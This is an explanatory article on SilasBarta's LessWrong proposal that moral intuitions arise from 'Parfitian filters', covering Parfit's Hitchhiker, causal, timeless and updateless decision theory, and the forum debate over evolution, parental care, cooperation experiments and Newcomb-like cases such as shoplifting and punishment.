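# The Parfitian filter: SilasBarta's idea and the LessWrong debate about it

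## What a Parfitian filter is

The Parfitian filter is an idea about where moral intuitions come from. SilasBarta proposed it in 2010 in a post titled *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The name comes from Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem originating with the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver rescues a dying traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once safe. A Parfitian filter is a situation that only minds disposed to give something up for a past benefit get through. SilasBarta claims that evolution has put our ancestors through many such filters, and that the sense of "something we should do" is how the resulting disposition feels to the person who has it.

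LessWrong readers disagreed about whether this kind of selection would change what people value or how they decide, whether everyday life contains any cases that need more than ordinary causal reasoning, and whether having been selected to pay gives anyone a reason to pay. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of the thought experiment.

### The rescue in the desert

In the usual telling, the traveller promises the driver a reward, and the driver can tell from the traveller's face whether the promise is honest. In SilasBarta's version, there is no promise, and the traveller and rescuer never speak. You are lost in the desert and near death when Omega, the highly reliable or perfect predictor of many LessWrong thought experiments, finds you. Omega will take you back to civilisation only if it predicts that you will give it $0.01 from your bank account after you recover; otherwise,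 it will leave you to die.

Removing the conversation also removes the promise, so a traveller who pays cannot be doing it to keep one. SilasBarta explains in a footnote that the price is absurdly low to make sure the scenario triggers the relevant intuitions.

If Omega never errs, the only travellers who wake up in the hospital are those who will go on to pay. They may understand that they have already received the benefit and that paying now can only bring a tiny cost, but they pay anyway. Omega doesn't rescue a traveller who would refuse to pay on the grounds that they were already safe.

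### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects you expect to be best. After the rescue, a traveller who follows it asks what paying would bring about. Omega has already made its prediction and acted on it, and paying can't change either. Paying therefore costs a cent and achieves nothing, so the traveller keeps the money. Omega foresees this and leaves the traveller in the desert. The causal reasoning itself is not mistaken. A follower of CDT who saw the desert coming and could make a later refusal impossible would do so, because binding oneself in advance does cause the rescue, but SilasBarta's traveller has no way to do this.

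The same structure appears in the older and better-known Newcomb's problem. You may take only the first of two boxes, or both. The second holds $1,000. The first holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that you would leave the second, and nothing otherwise. *Newcomb's Problem*, an introduction to the puzzle, supposes that the predictor, Omega, was right in all 67 earlier trials, perhaps by reasoning from brain scans. CDT favours taking both boxes, since the money is already in place. In Newcomb's problem you choose before you learn what the predictor did, whereas the hitchhiker chooses afterwards, a difference that matters below.

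Timeless decision theory (TDT) is the rule of choosing as if you were setting the output of the computation that you and any prediction of you share. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky built it by adding correlated computations to the networks that causal decision theorists use to represent which events affect which, and treating the decision-maker as one of those computations. If Omega predicts you by working out what your reasoning will produce, the same output, "pay" or "refuse", appears in Omega's prediction and in your decision at the hospital, so choosing "refuse" sets both to "refuse". Yudkowsky reports that TDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

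Whether TDT also recommends paying in the hitchhiker case is disputed, because the traveller knows about the rescue. Suppose the agent first accepts that it is alive in a hospital, then compares only the possibilities consistent with that. All of them include a rescue, so refusing seems to save a cent at no risk, and the TDT agent does no better than the CDT agent. The reply is that an agent who refuses would not have been in the hospital, so the agent may not hold the rescue fixed while varying the choice. It is hard to say who is right without an exact statement of how the theory handles evidence that arrives before the choice. One commenter on Yudkowsky's paper complained that it postpones the formal presentation of the algorithm and never returns to it.

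Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the difficulty by design, because an agent using it follows the policy that looks best before it learns which situation it is in. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to produce an output. An updateless agent does not use that string to rule out the possibilities that didn't happen. It ranks "pay if I wake up safe" above "keep the cent" because it survives and loses a cent under the first policy but dies under the second, and learning that it has been rescued doesn't change that ranking. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such advice more gently, as something like cooperating with your past self.

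Academic philosophers have mostly not adopted this family of theories. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist's referee report on a later paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to explain why they haven't and argues that the theory is wrong. SilasBarta's story about selection, however, assumes only that payers get rescued and refusers do not. A follower of CDT can accept that without conceding that paying is rational.

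### When the predictor makes mistakes

Omega's perfect accuracy makes the puzzle clear-cut, but paying is still advantageous if the predictor is considerably less accurate. As an illustration that is not from the post, suppose the predictor is right about any traveller with probability p, the rescue is worth V to the traveller, and the price is c.

A payer gets the rescue when the predictor is right, and then hands over the price, so a payer expects p(V − c). A refuser gets the rescue only when the predictor is wrong, and keeps everything, so a refuser expects (1 − p)V. Paying is the better policy when

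p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, which is the same as (2p − 1)V > pc.

If a predictor is right 60% of the time, the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the price is $1,000, the payer expects 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400 and the refuser expects 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%. At 60% accuracy, paying remains better up to a price of about $333,000.

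At exactly 50% accuracy the payer's advantage disappears, because the prediction no longer depends on whether the traveller would pay, and the payer just loses money. The calculation also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for payers and refusers. A refuser who is good at looking like a payer has a better chance of rescue than 1 − p.

Someone who has already been rescued still ends up with V − c by paying and V by refusing, whatever p was. Refusing is therefore better at the moment of payment, even though payers do better as a group.

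### Means that do not cause their ends

SilasBarta borrows two terms from chapter 7 of Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* to describe what the payer responds to. A causal means-end link, or CaMEL, holds when the act helps to bring about the goal, as turning the tap helps to fill a glass. A subjunctive acausal means-end link, or SAMEL, holds when the goal depends on what you would choose, though the act does not cause it. The hitchhiker's cent is linked to the rescue by a SAMEL. The payment did not cause the rescue, but there would have been no rescue if the traveller were someone who would withhold it.

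Drescher had already been working on a decision rule of this kind. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's reply to one of Drescher's proposals, describes an agent built to choose whichever action *implies* the set of facts about the universe it most prefers, given what it already knows. "Implies" is broader than "causes", and SAMELs are links in which an action implies a fact without causing it.

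The post uses choosing ice cream as an example. Picking your favourite flavour is not usually a moral matter, and you can choose well by considering only causal links. But suppose that eating your favourite flavour instead of the next best would shorten another person's life. SilasBarta says an ideal agent would then notice that deciding to go ahead suggests that other people in the same position will do the same, and have done the same, for the same reason. An agent who ignores such connections does no worse in the first case but may do worse in the second. According to the post, Drescher thinks people tend to call an act "ethical" when it implicitly recognises SAMELs and "selfish" when it recognises only CaMELs.

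This example is less clear-cut than the hitchhiker. By stipulation, eating the ice cream causes the harm to the other person, so anyone who cares about that person has an ordinary causal reason to pick another flavour. The acausal link matters only for a chooser who cares about nobody else. On other occasions, somebody else's ice cream would shorten that chooser's life, so the chooser has an interest in how people in general decide. The strength of that interest depends on how closely other people's reasoning resembles the chooser's own, and the post gives no estimate.

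### From the desert to natural selection

With these pieces in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Some situations reward a disposition to pay for benefits already received. Agents without the disposition do not get the benefit.
2. Genes carry ways of deciding from one generation to the next. They do so roughly, since a gene stores a decision theory only "lossily" and needs a body to unpack it.
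3. Where a lineage meets such situations again and again, selection removes the ways of deciding that would not pay. What remains is a population of payers.
4. These payers acquired the disposition long before any of them could analyse it. When they look for a future benefit to justify the payment, they find none.
5. They still feel a pull to pay. Because the pull does not rest on any expected gain, they file it separately from their ordinary wants, as "something we should do".

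An addendum, which SilasBarta credits to a comment by the user pjeby, spells out the parallel. Natural selection corresponds to Omega, the inherited mind to the hitchhiker, and being copied into the next generation to the rescue. A mind gets to decide whether to pay only if it already had the right way of deciding.

Even a poor filter can do this, given time. Suppose equal numbers of payers and refusers pass through the 60% predictor from the earlier example. Three payers survive for every two refusers. If the survivors reproduce and each generation meets the same filter, the ratio of payers to refusers grows by half each time, and after ten generations payers make up about 98% of the population. This assumes that offspring inherit their parents' disposition, and it ignores the cost of paying, which would slow the change. The calculation shows that step 3 is coherent, but it is no evidence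 that our ancestors met such filters often enough to matter. The post offers little on that point beyond the example of parents' care for their children.

For step 5, SilasBarta relies on a passage from Drescher, who compares the pull towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem with the pull towards altruism. You can feel either and still act against it. Drescher speculates that both come from machinery that recognises means-end relations in general, and that selection favoured this machinery because it worked "without insisting that they be causal". Drescher also suggests that people who do not understand the pull in these terms tend to experience it as a brute sense that others *deserve* good treatment or, in the case of retribution, bad treatment. SilasBarta's version is slightly different. In Drescher's account, selection built a faculty that detects acausal links, whereas SilasBarta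 treats selection itself as one of the predictors that the mind has to satisfy. SilasBarta's version could be true of a creature that lacked this faculty but behaved as if it had it.

The post draws three conclusions. First, moral intuitions are the intuitions that selection favoured because they "saw optimality in the absence of a causal link". Second, SilasBarta concludes that they arose because agents with these intuitions passed through filters, such as evolution, that weed out agents without them. Third, people treat morality as a separate category because moral intuitions all raise the apparent value of acts that bring the agent no causal benefit, and people notice this common feature when they distinguish moral questions from questions about flavours.

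SilasBarta also applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two accomplices gains by informing on the other, and to the philosopher Joshua Greene's criticism of people who cannot give reasons for their moral verdicts. He concludes that a good way of making decisions should count SAMELs "on par with" causal consequences.

### How far the idea travelled

The post was a "non-political follow-up" to *Ungrateful Hitchhikers*, a piece on SilasBarta's own blog that used the hitchhiker as a model for intellectual property. Much of the early discussion on LessWrong strayed from the post's topic. Commenters argued at length about whether human beings maximise anything at all, and at one point SilasBarta asked a participant to stop using the thread to promote a rival theory of behaviour.

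A stored copy of the post lists 16 incoming links from within the forum, two from posts and fourteen from comments. The links date from 29 September 2010 to 13 July 2018, but thirteen are from before the end of October 2011. One of the two linking posts is a March 2012 primer on decision theories, with 109 points. The other, with 25 points, lists everyday situations that resemble Newcomb's problem.

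At least four of the sixteen links are SilasBarta's own. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog essay hostile to the whole approach, attributes the list of everyday situations to SilasBarta. Two more links are in comments on a January 2011 discussion of Yudkowsky's paper, where the commenter calls the filter article "my article" and one "I wrote". The fourth is in a March 2011 comment under *Crime and punishment*, a post about deterrence, and is also described as "my article". The post's author allowed that SilasBarta might have been making a good point, but found the comments "impenetrable". A fifth link, in a January 2011 thread on deontological decision theory, is probably SilasBarta's too, because an apparent reply to it begins by praising "your article".

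The list doesn't name the other eleven. The 2018 link is the most likely sign that someone else remembered the idea. It comes from a discussion of Bayesian probability in which a commenter said LessWrong readers had long known that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, and tried to recall the older posts that had said so.

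## Did selection change our values or our way of deciding?

If a filter lets through only people who pay, they might pay because they care about whoever receives the payment, or they might care only about themselves and have an unusual way of making decisions. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta prefers the second explanation and extends it from hitchhikers to parents and prisoners. Several commenters thought the first explanation was enough.

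### The paired theories

SilasBarta sets out three pairs of theories, one each for a hitchhiker, a parent and a prisoner. In one theory of each pair, the person's utility function, a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome, gives positive weight to somebody else. The hitchhiker likes Omega to have the cent, the parent values the child's welfare, and the prisoner would be hurt to see an accomplice go to jail. In the other theory, the same people give weight only to themselves, but they can decide only in ways that survived selection. The selfish hitchhiker pays because travellers who decided differently died in the desert.

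SilasBarta calls the hitchhiker theories observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behaviour. The traveller pays in both, so an onlooker at the hospital couldn't tell which is true. SilasBarta therefore appeals to simplicity. One theory adds a fondness for Omega as a terminal value, something valued for its own sake and not as a means, and a rather strange one. The other only limits the traveller to ways of deciding that survive the filter. This limit is supposed to add no extra complexity, because a traveller who was fond of Omega would also have had to get through the filter.

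SilasBarta claims that parents' love for their children leads them to act as a self-interested being with a good decision theory would.

### Is the selfish theory simpler?

Both theories include selection, but selection only implies that the survivors pay. "A decision theory that survived" identifies a mechanism by its result, and one can describe values the same way, just as briefly, by saying that the traveller is an ordinary maximiser with whatever utility function survived. To predict how much a parent will give up for a child, the theory that selection changed our values needs a number for how much the child's welfare counts, while the theory that it changed our way of deciding needs one for how much weight the parent gives to SAMELs, the acausal links between choices and goals. The commenter Perplexed asked what that weight was, and whether one had to know our evolutionary history to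 work it out. SilasBarta answered that the exact weight was beyond the scope of the article.

Another commenter was frustrated that the post never specified a decision theory that would survive. SilasBarta replied that any theory giving weight to SAMELs would, which the commenter found "borderline tautological". SilasBarta then said that the reasoning behind the payment doesn't matter, and listed people who would get through, including those who feel honour-bound, feel grateful, fear hellfire, or just like transferring money to beings like Omega. But people who just like transferring money to such beings have exactly the terminal value that the simplicity argument was supposed to remove.

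The simplicity argument is stronger when there are many behaviours to explain. When a commenter asked what the post added to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, SilasBarta answered that it avoids a utility function "peppered with numerous terminal values" such as honour and gratefulness. A single rule that produced parental care, promise-keeping and loyalty would be simpler than a separate value for each. But SilasBarta later conceded that a general tendency to act on SAMELs probably isn't the same machinery that drives people to have and raise children. If each behaviour has its own machinery, the theory loses most of this advantage. As it stands, the simplicity argument doesn't favour either theory.

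### Perplexed's alternative

Perplexed disliked examples with omniscient beings, and preferred to assume that selection gave us a roughly rational decision theory and fine-tuned our utility functions. The driver in the hitchhiker story can then be human. The traveller promises to pay, and the driver judges from the traveller's body language that the promise is probably sincere and offers a lift. In town the traveller pays, because breaking the promise would be worse than losing the money. Both are maximising utility in the ordinary way. Selection has given people an aversion to breaking promises, which Perplexed calls an "honor" module, and has made them poor liars and reasonable judges of other people's lies.

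Perplexed deals with the other cases in the same way. Parents include their children's welfare in their utility functions. The real payoffs for prisoners who refuse to inform on each other would include a large penalty for being a rat, which the textbook payoffs leave out.

SilasBarta answered that being bad at lying is the product of a Parfitian filter. You might like to be able to lie now, but people treated you better in the past because you couldn't. This is a fair point about where the trait came from, but it doesn't show that people with the trait decide in an unusual way. SilasBarta also pointed out that the traveller in the post never speaks to Omega, so explaining the payment by honesty means saying that the traveller values keeping a promise nobody received. Perplexed found this silent version unrealistic and refused to consider it, arguing that only the spoken version comes up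 often enough to matter to natural selection. That is a reasonable claim about human evolution, but it doesn't help with the silent case as a problem in decision theory.

Another commenter thought that neither utility nor acausal links described promise-keeping well, and suggested the philosopher Robert Nozick's term "side constraint", meaning a limit on how one may pursue one's goals. Perplexed replied that almost everyone will break a promise if the stakes are high enough, so the aversion to breaking promises must be finite. This is evidence against an absolute constraint, but not against SilasBarta's view, since a large enough causal benefit could outweigh a SAMEL too.

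### Red flowers and Hamilton's rule

Perplexed also offered a parable that Perplexed thought made SilasBarta's argument better than the hitchhiker did. You are a red flower in a field of red flowers, and a bee has just delivered pollen. Nectar takes resources to make, and the bee has already done what you wanted. The reason to give it nectar anyway is that the other red flowers are your siblings, and if your genes make you cheat the bee, theirs make them cheat it too. If you all cheat, the bee, which need not be omniscient, lands on a few red flowers, finds no nectar and moves to the white flowers in the next field, and next year there are no red flowers.

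A reader asked whether this was group selection, the disputed idea that a trait can spread because it benefits a whole group. The reader suggested that flowers with better nectar would simply attract more bees. Perplexed replied that a bee can't detect nectar until it has landed, and preferred to call the process kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives who carry copies of the same genes.

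Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, selection favours such help when rB exceeds C. C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to its relatives, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely they are related. Suppose a flower that gives nectar makes two fewer seeds, and the bee's return visits give the flower's full siblings five extra seeds in total. For full siblings r is 1/2, so rB is 2.5. That is more than C, which is 2, so giving nectar spreads. If they were only half-siblings, r would be 1/4 and rB 1.25, so withholding nectar would spread instead.

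SilasBarta thought the flowers were very similar to the parents in the post. Perplexed came to see natural selection as a kind of Omega, and urged people working on timeless and updateless decision theory to study Hamilton's rule. But the rule can't be used to tell whether selection changed values or ways of deciding, because the inequality is the same whether a helper acts from love or from acausal self-interest, and a flower gives nectar without either motive.

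### Does parental care fit the pattern?

One commenter divided the hitchhiker problem into steps: Omega examines the agent and offers a deal, the agent accepts, Omega provides the benefit, and the agent pays Omega. With parenthood, nobody examines the parent or offers anything, and the child who receives the care didn't provide the benefit. The commenter added that natural selection is a process, like supply and demand, not an agent.

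SilasBarta replied that the parallel needs only an optimisation process that does what Omega would do, and that the post's version of the problem leaves out any contract by design. This seems right about selection, since lineages of neglectful parents die out whether or not anyone intends it. The change of recipient is harder to dismiss. SilasBarta explains the urge to pay Omega as something like gratitude, a sense that Omega deserves the money. A newborn hasn't done anything for its parents, so what they feel towards it must be something other than gratitude.

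The same commenter suggested a test. Hitchhikers pay Omega, but they wouldn't pay "Nomega", a predictor who wasn't there to give them a ride. So if parents make sacrifices for their children even though their own parents made none for them, the parallel is poor, and they more likely just value their children. SilasBarta largely accepted this for the first animal that cared for its young, whose behaviour must have come from a random change in its psychology. But its descendants would not exist without parental care, and SilasBarta maintained that they act as though they recognised this. The same reply could cover a devoted parent today who was abandoned as a child, since their earlier ancestors still cared for their young. But then the "decision theory" is a fixed disposition to look after one's children regardless of what one received, and it's hard to see how this differs from valuing them.

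Another commenter doubted that any decision theory yet proposed would make a purely selfish parent care for children. The nearest candidate is probably updateless decision theory, which compares whole policies. A selfish parent using it might reason that under a policy of neglect, their own parents would have neglected them too. This reasoning works only if the grandparents' behaviour came from the same computation as the parent's choice, but real grandparents did not use an updateless algorithm to decide what to do. SilasBarta's broad category of theories that give weight to SAMELs does not supply a derivation of parental care from purely selfish values.

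It may also have been easier for selection to change what creatures want than how they decide. One commenter suggested that evolution began with selfish creatures that reasoned causally and, because evolution is short-sighted, it made "a quick hack to the utility function" instead of improving their decision theory. Another thought it virtually certain that selection had altered the payoffs in some cases, perhaps alongside a change in decision theory. This commenter also noted that people find acausal reasons very strange and accept them only after long reflection. SilasBarta replied that people need not consciously recognise the acausal links. For parental care, a change in values still seems the more plausible explanation, because an animal can feed its young without representing anyone's choices.

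The commenter who had proposed the steps was eventually persuaded about parents, though not yet about the wider theory. The commenter was persuaded because many adults of breeding age do not want children, which would be unexpected if concern for children were a terminal value. But this evidence doesn't support the conclusion, because someone can value the welfare of any children they have without wanting to have any, just as someone can dislike seeing dogs suffer without wanting a dog. SilasBarta had mentioned people who don't want children but care for them after becoming parents unintentionally, and a utility function that counts existing children predicts that. Terminal values can also vary from person to person. Childless adults are no easier for SilasBarta's theory to explain, since a filter on reproduction ought to remove people who avoid reproducing. The commenter had already given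 the better explanation that selection only had to produce a desire for sex, not for children.

### What choices can reveal

According to Perplexed, the theory that parents value their children has an advantage because economists can measure such values by revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose. Perplexed thought a hidden, purely selfish utility function would be hard to measure even in principle. SilasBarta replied that choices never identify a unique utility function. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think they are more likely to get the apple. The argument ended when Perplexed concluded that the two disagreed about what "revealed preference" meant and were probably both wrong.

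SilasBarta is right about single choices. Standard revealed-preference methods assume that the chooser is maximising something in the usual way, so they can't test that assumption on their own. But an experimenter can change the situation so that the person is certain to get whichever fruit they reach for, and then the explanation from beliefs no longer works. Perplexed suggested a similar test for the hitchhiker, comparing what travellers pay with and without a promise.

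The same approach could separate the two theories of why people cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky had argued that the story about prisoners is misleading, because real people care about their accomplices and so don't have the stated payoffs. SilasBarta suggests that the payoffs are accurate and that the players' way of deciding makes them cooperate anyway. Suppose a coin toss has already fixed your partner's move, and your partner will keep the winnings. You still have a reason to cooperate if you care about your partner, but not if you are selfish and rely on a link between your choice and your partner's. So the theories are not strictly equivalent, although SilasBarta could answer that an evolved disposition might make selfish players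 cooperate in such an unusual game even without that link.

Ordinary experiments are less informative. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) used four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation, and each participant played once. As the payoff rose, the share who cooperated rose from 23% to 60%. Players who care about their partners would behave like this, but so would selfish players who expect their partners to choose as they do, because mutual cooperation now earns both players more. Shields (2022) points out that the design can't even separate three kinds of concern for others: wanting the largest total payoff, wanting the worst-off player to do as well as possible, and disliking inequality.

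### Cheats and the arms race

Both theories face the objection that an organism could get through the filter by fooling Omega. An organism that is rescued and keeps its money does better than one that pays. One commenter argued that evolutionary games rarely have stable equilibria, because whenever a new signal appears, some organism learns to fake it.

Whether honest payers persist depends on how often cheats get caught. Suppose a rescue is worth V and costs the traveller c, and that rescuers always help honest travellers but recognise a cheat with probability d. An honest traveller gets V − c, and a cheat gets (1 − d)V on average. Honesty does better when

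V − c > (1 − d)V, which is the same as dV > c.

If the rescue is worth 100, rescuers need to catch just over one cheat in ten when the price is 10, and more than six in ten when it is 60.

Rescuers may also turn away honest travellers by mistake. If this happens with probability e, the condition becomes (d − e)V > (1 − e)c, so general suspicion doesn't help. Rescuers have to tell the two kinds of traveller apart. If they judge each kind correctly 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of the 60% predictor, the rescue has to be worth more than three times its price.

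These probabilities can change. Cheats lower d by getting better at lying, and rescuers gain more from looking carefully when they meet more cheats. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes one possible outcome as a standoff in which each side must keep investing just to stay level, but says one side could also pull ahead. The objection doesn't apply to parental care because, as another commenter observed, that process has no agent to fool. Parents who only look devoted leave fewer surviving children.

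Some theorists think that emotions keep the signals honest. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, describe a model close to Perplexed's account, in which sympathy and gratitude make people generous and also produce expressions that are hard to fake. But they note that any mutation that let defectors fake these expressions easily would eventually spread. They consider a continuing arms race more plausible, with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation.

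### Can people tell who will cooperate?

The best-known experiment on this is by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993). They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other. The players could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each player predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were better than chance.

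Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) reported three similar studies in *We can see inside*. The first, with 60 participants, found no sign that players could predict whether their partners would cooperate, but the second and third found some. They pooled these results with those of Frank and colleagues and two other groups. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results varied widely across the six studies.

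If players are equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that they are right about 60% of the time. That accuracy would protect honest hitchhikers whenever a rescue is worth more than three times its price, but it would not protect cooperators in the game Frank and colleagues used. That game paid each player $2 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection. A defector whose partner cooperated got $3, and the partner got nothing. If people cooperated only with partners they expected to cooperate, and were right 60% of the time, a cooperator would average $1.20 and a defector $1.80.

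Manson and colleagues got a different result when they didn't announce the game in advance. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, in what the students thought was a study of small talk, and then play the game. Afterward the students guessed how their partners had treated them. Of 206 guesses, 109 were correct, when about 108 would be expected by chance. Earlier experiments with unannounced games had found some accuracy, in one case only among very trusting people, so the evidence is mixed. Still, guesses have been most consistently accurate in studies where people knew about the game beforehand and could make promises about it. This fits Perplexed's version, in which the hitchhiker can talk, better than SilasBarta's version, in which he is silent.

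In about 87% of these guesses, students expected their partner to make the same move they had made. Selfish players who treat their own choice as a sign of their partner's would guess this way. So would people who cooperate only with those they trust, or who adjust their beliefs to justify what they have done. The last explanation is possible because the students guessed after choosing.

The players also may not have believed that they would never meet again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) explain that selection favours cooperating only when the future exchanges that cheating would end are worth more than the gain from cheating. In a truly one-shot encounter, the equilibrium strategy is always to defect. Sparks and colleagues suspect that students at the same university who have just talked face to face think their choices might affect them later, whatever the experimenter tells them.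 Some of the cooperation in these experiments may therefore have an ordinary causal explanation.

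## Do everyday cases need non-causal reasoning?

In January 2011, a reader discussing Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory asked why anyone cares about Newcomb's problem. SilasBarta replied that similar problems turn up in ordinary life, and previewed a list he was compiling, which included shoplifting, hazing, costly punishment and spreading one's genes. Later that year he posted the full list of fifteen entries, ordered roughly from most to least realistic. If he is right, people regularly do well by acting in ways that causal decision theory can't justify. Many commenters thought fear of getting caught and concern for reputation would explain the same behaviour.

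### What the cases have in common

According to SilasBarta, the common thread is that you "would not be in a position to enjoy a larger benefit" without being willing to accept some harm in at least some of the ways things might turn out. The benefit can be just a better chance of something, and in many cases the link exists because your decisions are correlated with other people's. He doesn't always say who plays Omega, but the roles in four of the entries seem to be these:

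| Case | Who plays Omega | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Merchants deciding where to open and how closely to guard the goods | Well-stocked shops with low prices and light security | Leaving goods you could have stolen |
| Cheating on tests | People deciding how far to trust the scores | A score that tells others what you can do | Giving up a higher score than you deserve |
| Costly punishment | People considering a crime | A low crime rate | Spending more on punishing a crime than the punishment will save |
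| Hazing | Earlier members of the group | A lower chance that they haze you | Sparing newcomers even if earlier members hazed you |

One commenter asked whether a plain gamble would also fit. If a coin toss costs you $5 on tails and earns you $6 on heads, you can't win the $6 unless you are willing to lose the $5. SilasBarta agreed that this fits the common pattern, and said that with a large enough prize it becomes Counterfactual Mugging, the last entry on the list. In that problem, Omega asks you for money after you have lost a coin toss. Omega would have given you far more if you had won, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing.

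These two cases differ in whether paying can cause a benefit. A gambler puts up the stake before the toss, which causes a chance of winning worth 50 cents on average, so CDT recommends the bet. In Counterfactual Mugging, the toss is over when Omega asks for the money, and paying achieves nothing however large the prize was. SilasBarta's definition is therefore too broad, and needs the further condition that when the time comes to bear the cost, its future effects don't make it worthwhile. Another commenter said much the same, that a problem is like Newcomb's only if TDT gets it right and CDT gets it wrong.

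### Shoplifting and cheating

SilasBarta asked for a causal explanation of four facts: shoplifting is easy, most people don't do it, merchants accurately predict how much will happen, and each person would gain by stealing. Perplexed rejected the assumption that stealing is almost risk-free, and said people are afraid of the security guard and the public shame. Another commenter suggested that people fear shame more than makes sense today because our ancestors could not easily move away and start again.

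SilasBarta answered that shops adjust their security to the neighbourhood but never stop everyone, so they depend on some people not stealing even when they could get away with it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how those people reason. He also said that if they were simply overestimating the risk, we would still have to explain why they make such a useful mistake. His explanation was that regions with better norms, or with more exaggerated ideas of how hard it is to shoplift, outcompete the rest. Economic competition then acts as a Parfitian filter, with ideas in place of genes. In the entry on his list, he also allows for shoppers with "incorrect beliefs about the success probability". But a shopper who doesn't steal for fear of getting caught is using causal reasoning with a false premise. If such shoppers pass the filter, the case can't show that anyone needs non-causal reasoning.

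This filter also works on regions more than on individuals. Omega leaves each refuser in the desert, but a thief in an honest neighbourhood gets the same low prices as everyone else. One commenter noted that in several entries the second "you" should be "many people in your society".

Suppose a shop has 1,000 regular customers, and each theft of $20 costs them a total of $40 through higher prices and locked cabinets. A lone thief gains $20 and bears 4 cents of the cost. A selfish customer would do better by not stealing only if more than 500 of the 1,000 would make the same choice as that customer, whether to steal or not.

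SilasBarta thought the case was still Newcomb-like after the change of wording. He argued that someone who steals because only other people will suffer already lives in a world with more theft than there would be if people who think that way were different. This gives a selfish person a reason not to steal, but only if the group of people who think alike is very large. Even then, the shopper can already see what the shops are like, and SilasBarta compared the situation to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A commenter made a similar point about voting, another entry on the list, arguing that we learn much more about our society from seeing how many people vote than from our own vote.

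Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* nevertheless calls voting perhaps the most realistic case, since a large electorate probably contains some people similar to you. Voting is a better example than shoplifting in one respect: you vote before you know the result, so your choice can still be evidence about what similar people are doing.

The causal explanation for why students don't write exam answers on their hands is that they worry the proctor will see. SilasBarta replied that there is always a stronger way to cheat. If the proctor checks hands, students can smuggle in notes, and if the proctor strip-searches them, a student can send the answers in a hidden code. He thought any explanation of why they don't go that far would depend partly on students acting as if they cared that widespread cheating makes scores worthless. But each step takes more effort or more accomplices than the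 last, and a student will stop when the next one takes more trouble than the grade is worth. His critic added that students often do cheat even though it ruins the test, just as fishermen often overfish the stocks they depend on.

### Punishing after the crime

Costly punishment is a stronger example. SilasBarta says that criminals can "money-pump" a society that considers only causal consequences, by pointing out that punishment is expensive and can't change the past. A commenter replied with the example of a judge who tells a murderer that nothing will bring the victims back, but that other people will think twice when they remember the body on the gallows. The commenter thinks that punishment always has a forward-looking justification, and that a judge who forgets about deterrence is a bad judge.

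SilasBarta thought this left out two facts, which he credited to orthonormal and other posters. A punishment can deter people even if nobody has ever used it, and past punishments stop deterring people once the authorities promise not to punish that crime again. In one example, the President announces on television that refusing to pay taxes is no longer a crime. Tax evaders have still gone to prison in the past, but the deterrent effect disappears overnight.

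In the thread under *Crime and punishment*, the user FAWS separated the deterrence that comes from being a society that punishes crimes, which SilasBarta calls subjunctive, from the causal deterrence that comes from people seeing particular criminals punished. Another commenter imagined a city that hires Robocop, which is programmed to shoot violent criminals and whose source code is public. A criminal mastermind reads the code and puts his plans on hold, while an ordinary hoodlum changes his behaviour only after seeing other criminals shot. The mastermind would still hold back even if a subtle bug kept Robocop from ever loading its gun.

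These examples show that criminals respond to what they expect to happen to them, but not that the punisher needs a non-causal reason to punish. Carrying out sentences is one way to maintain that expectation, and the President's announcement causes it to collapse in the ordinary way. The faulty Robocop is awkward for SilasBarta's argument, because a robot that would never fire deters the mastermind as well as one that would. A real willingness to punish matters only as far as criminals can tell it from a bluff. SilasBarta seems to accept this, since he limits his claim to people who model the rest of society correctly.

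He also proposed a harder version that does separate the two accounts, in which punishing loses more than it saves, even counting everyone it will deter in future. If a crime causes a loss of 100, and punishing it causes a further loss of 60 but prevents a later loss of 40, someone who reasons causally won't punish, because it would mean a net loss of 20. Suppose ten people are considering a crime and can foresee the response, and nine of them would give up the idea if they expected punishment. A society that punishes suffers one crime and loses 120, while a society that doesn't suffers ten crimes and loses 1,000. The punishing society does much better, even though it loses 20 each time it punishes.

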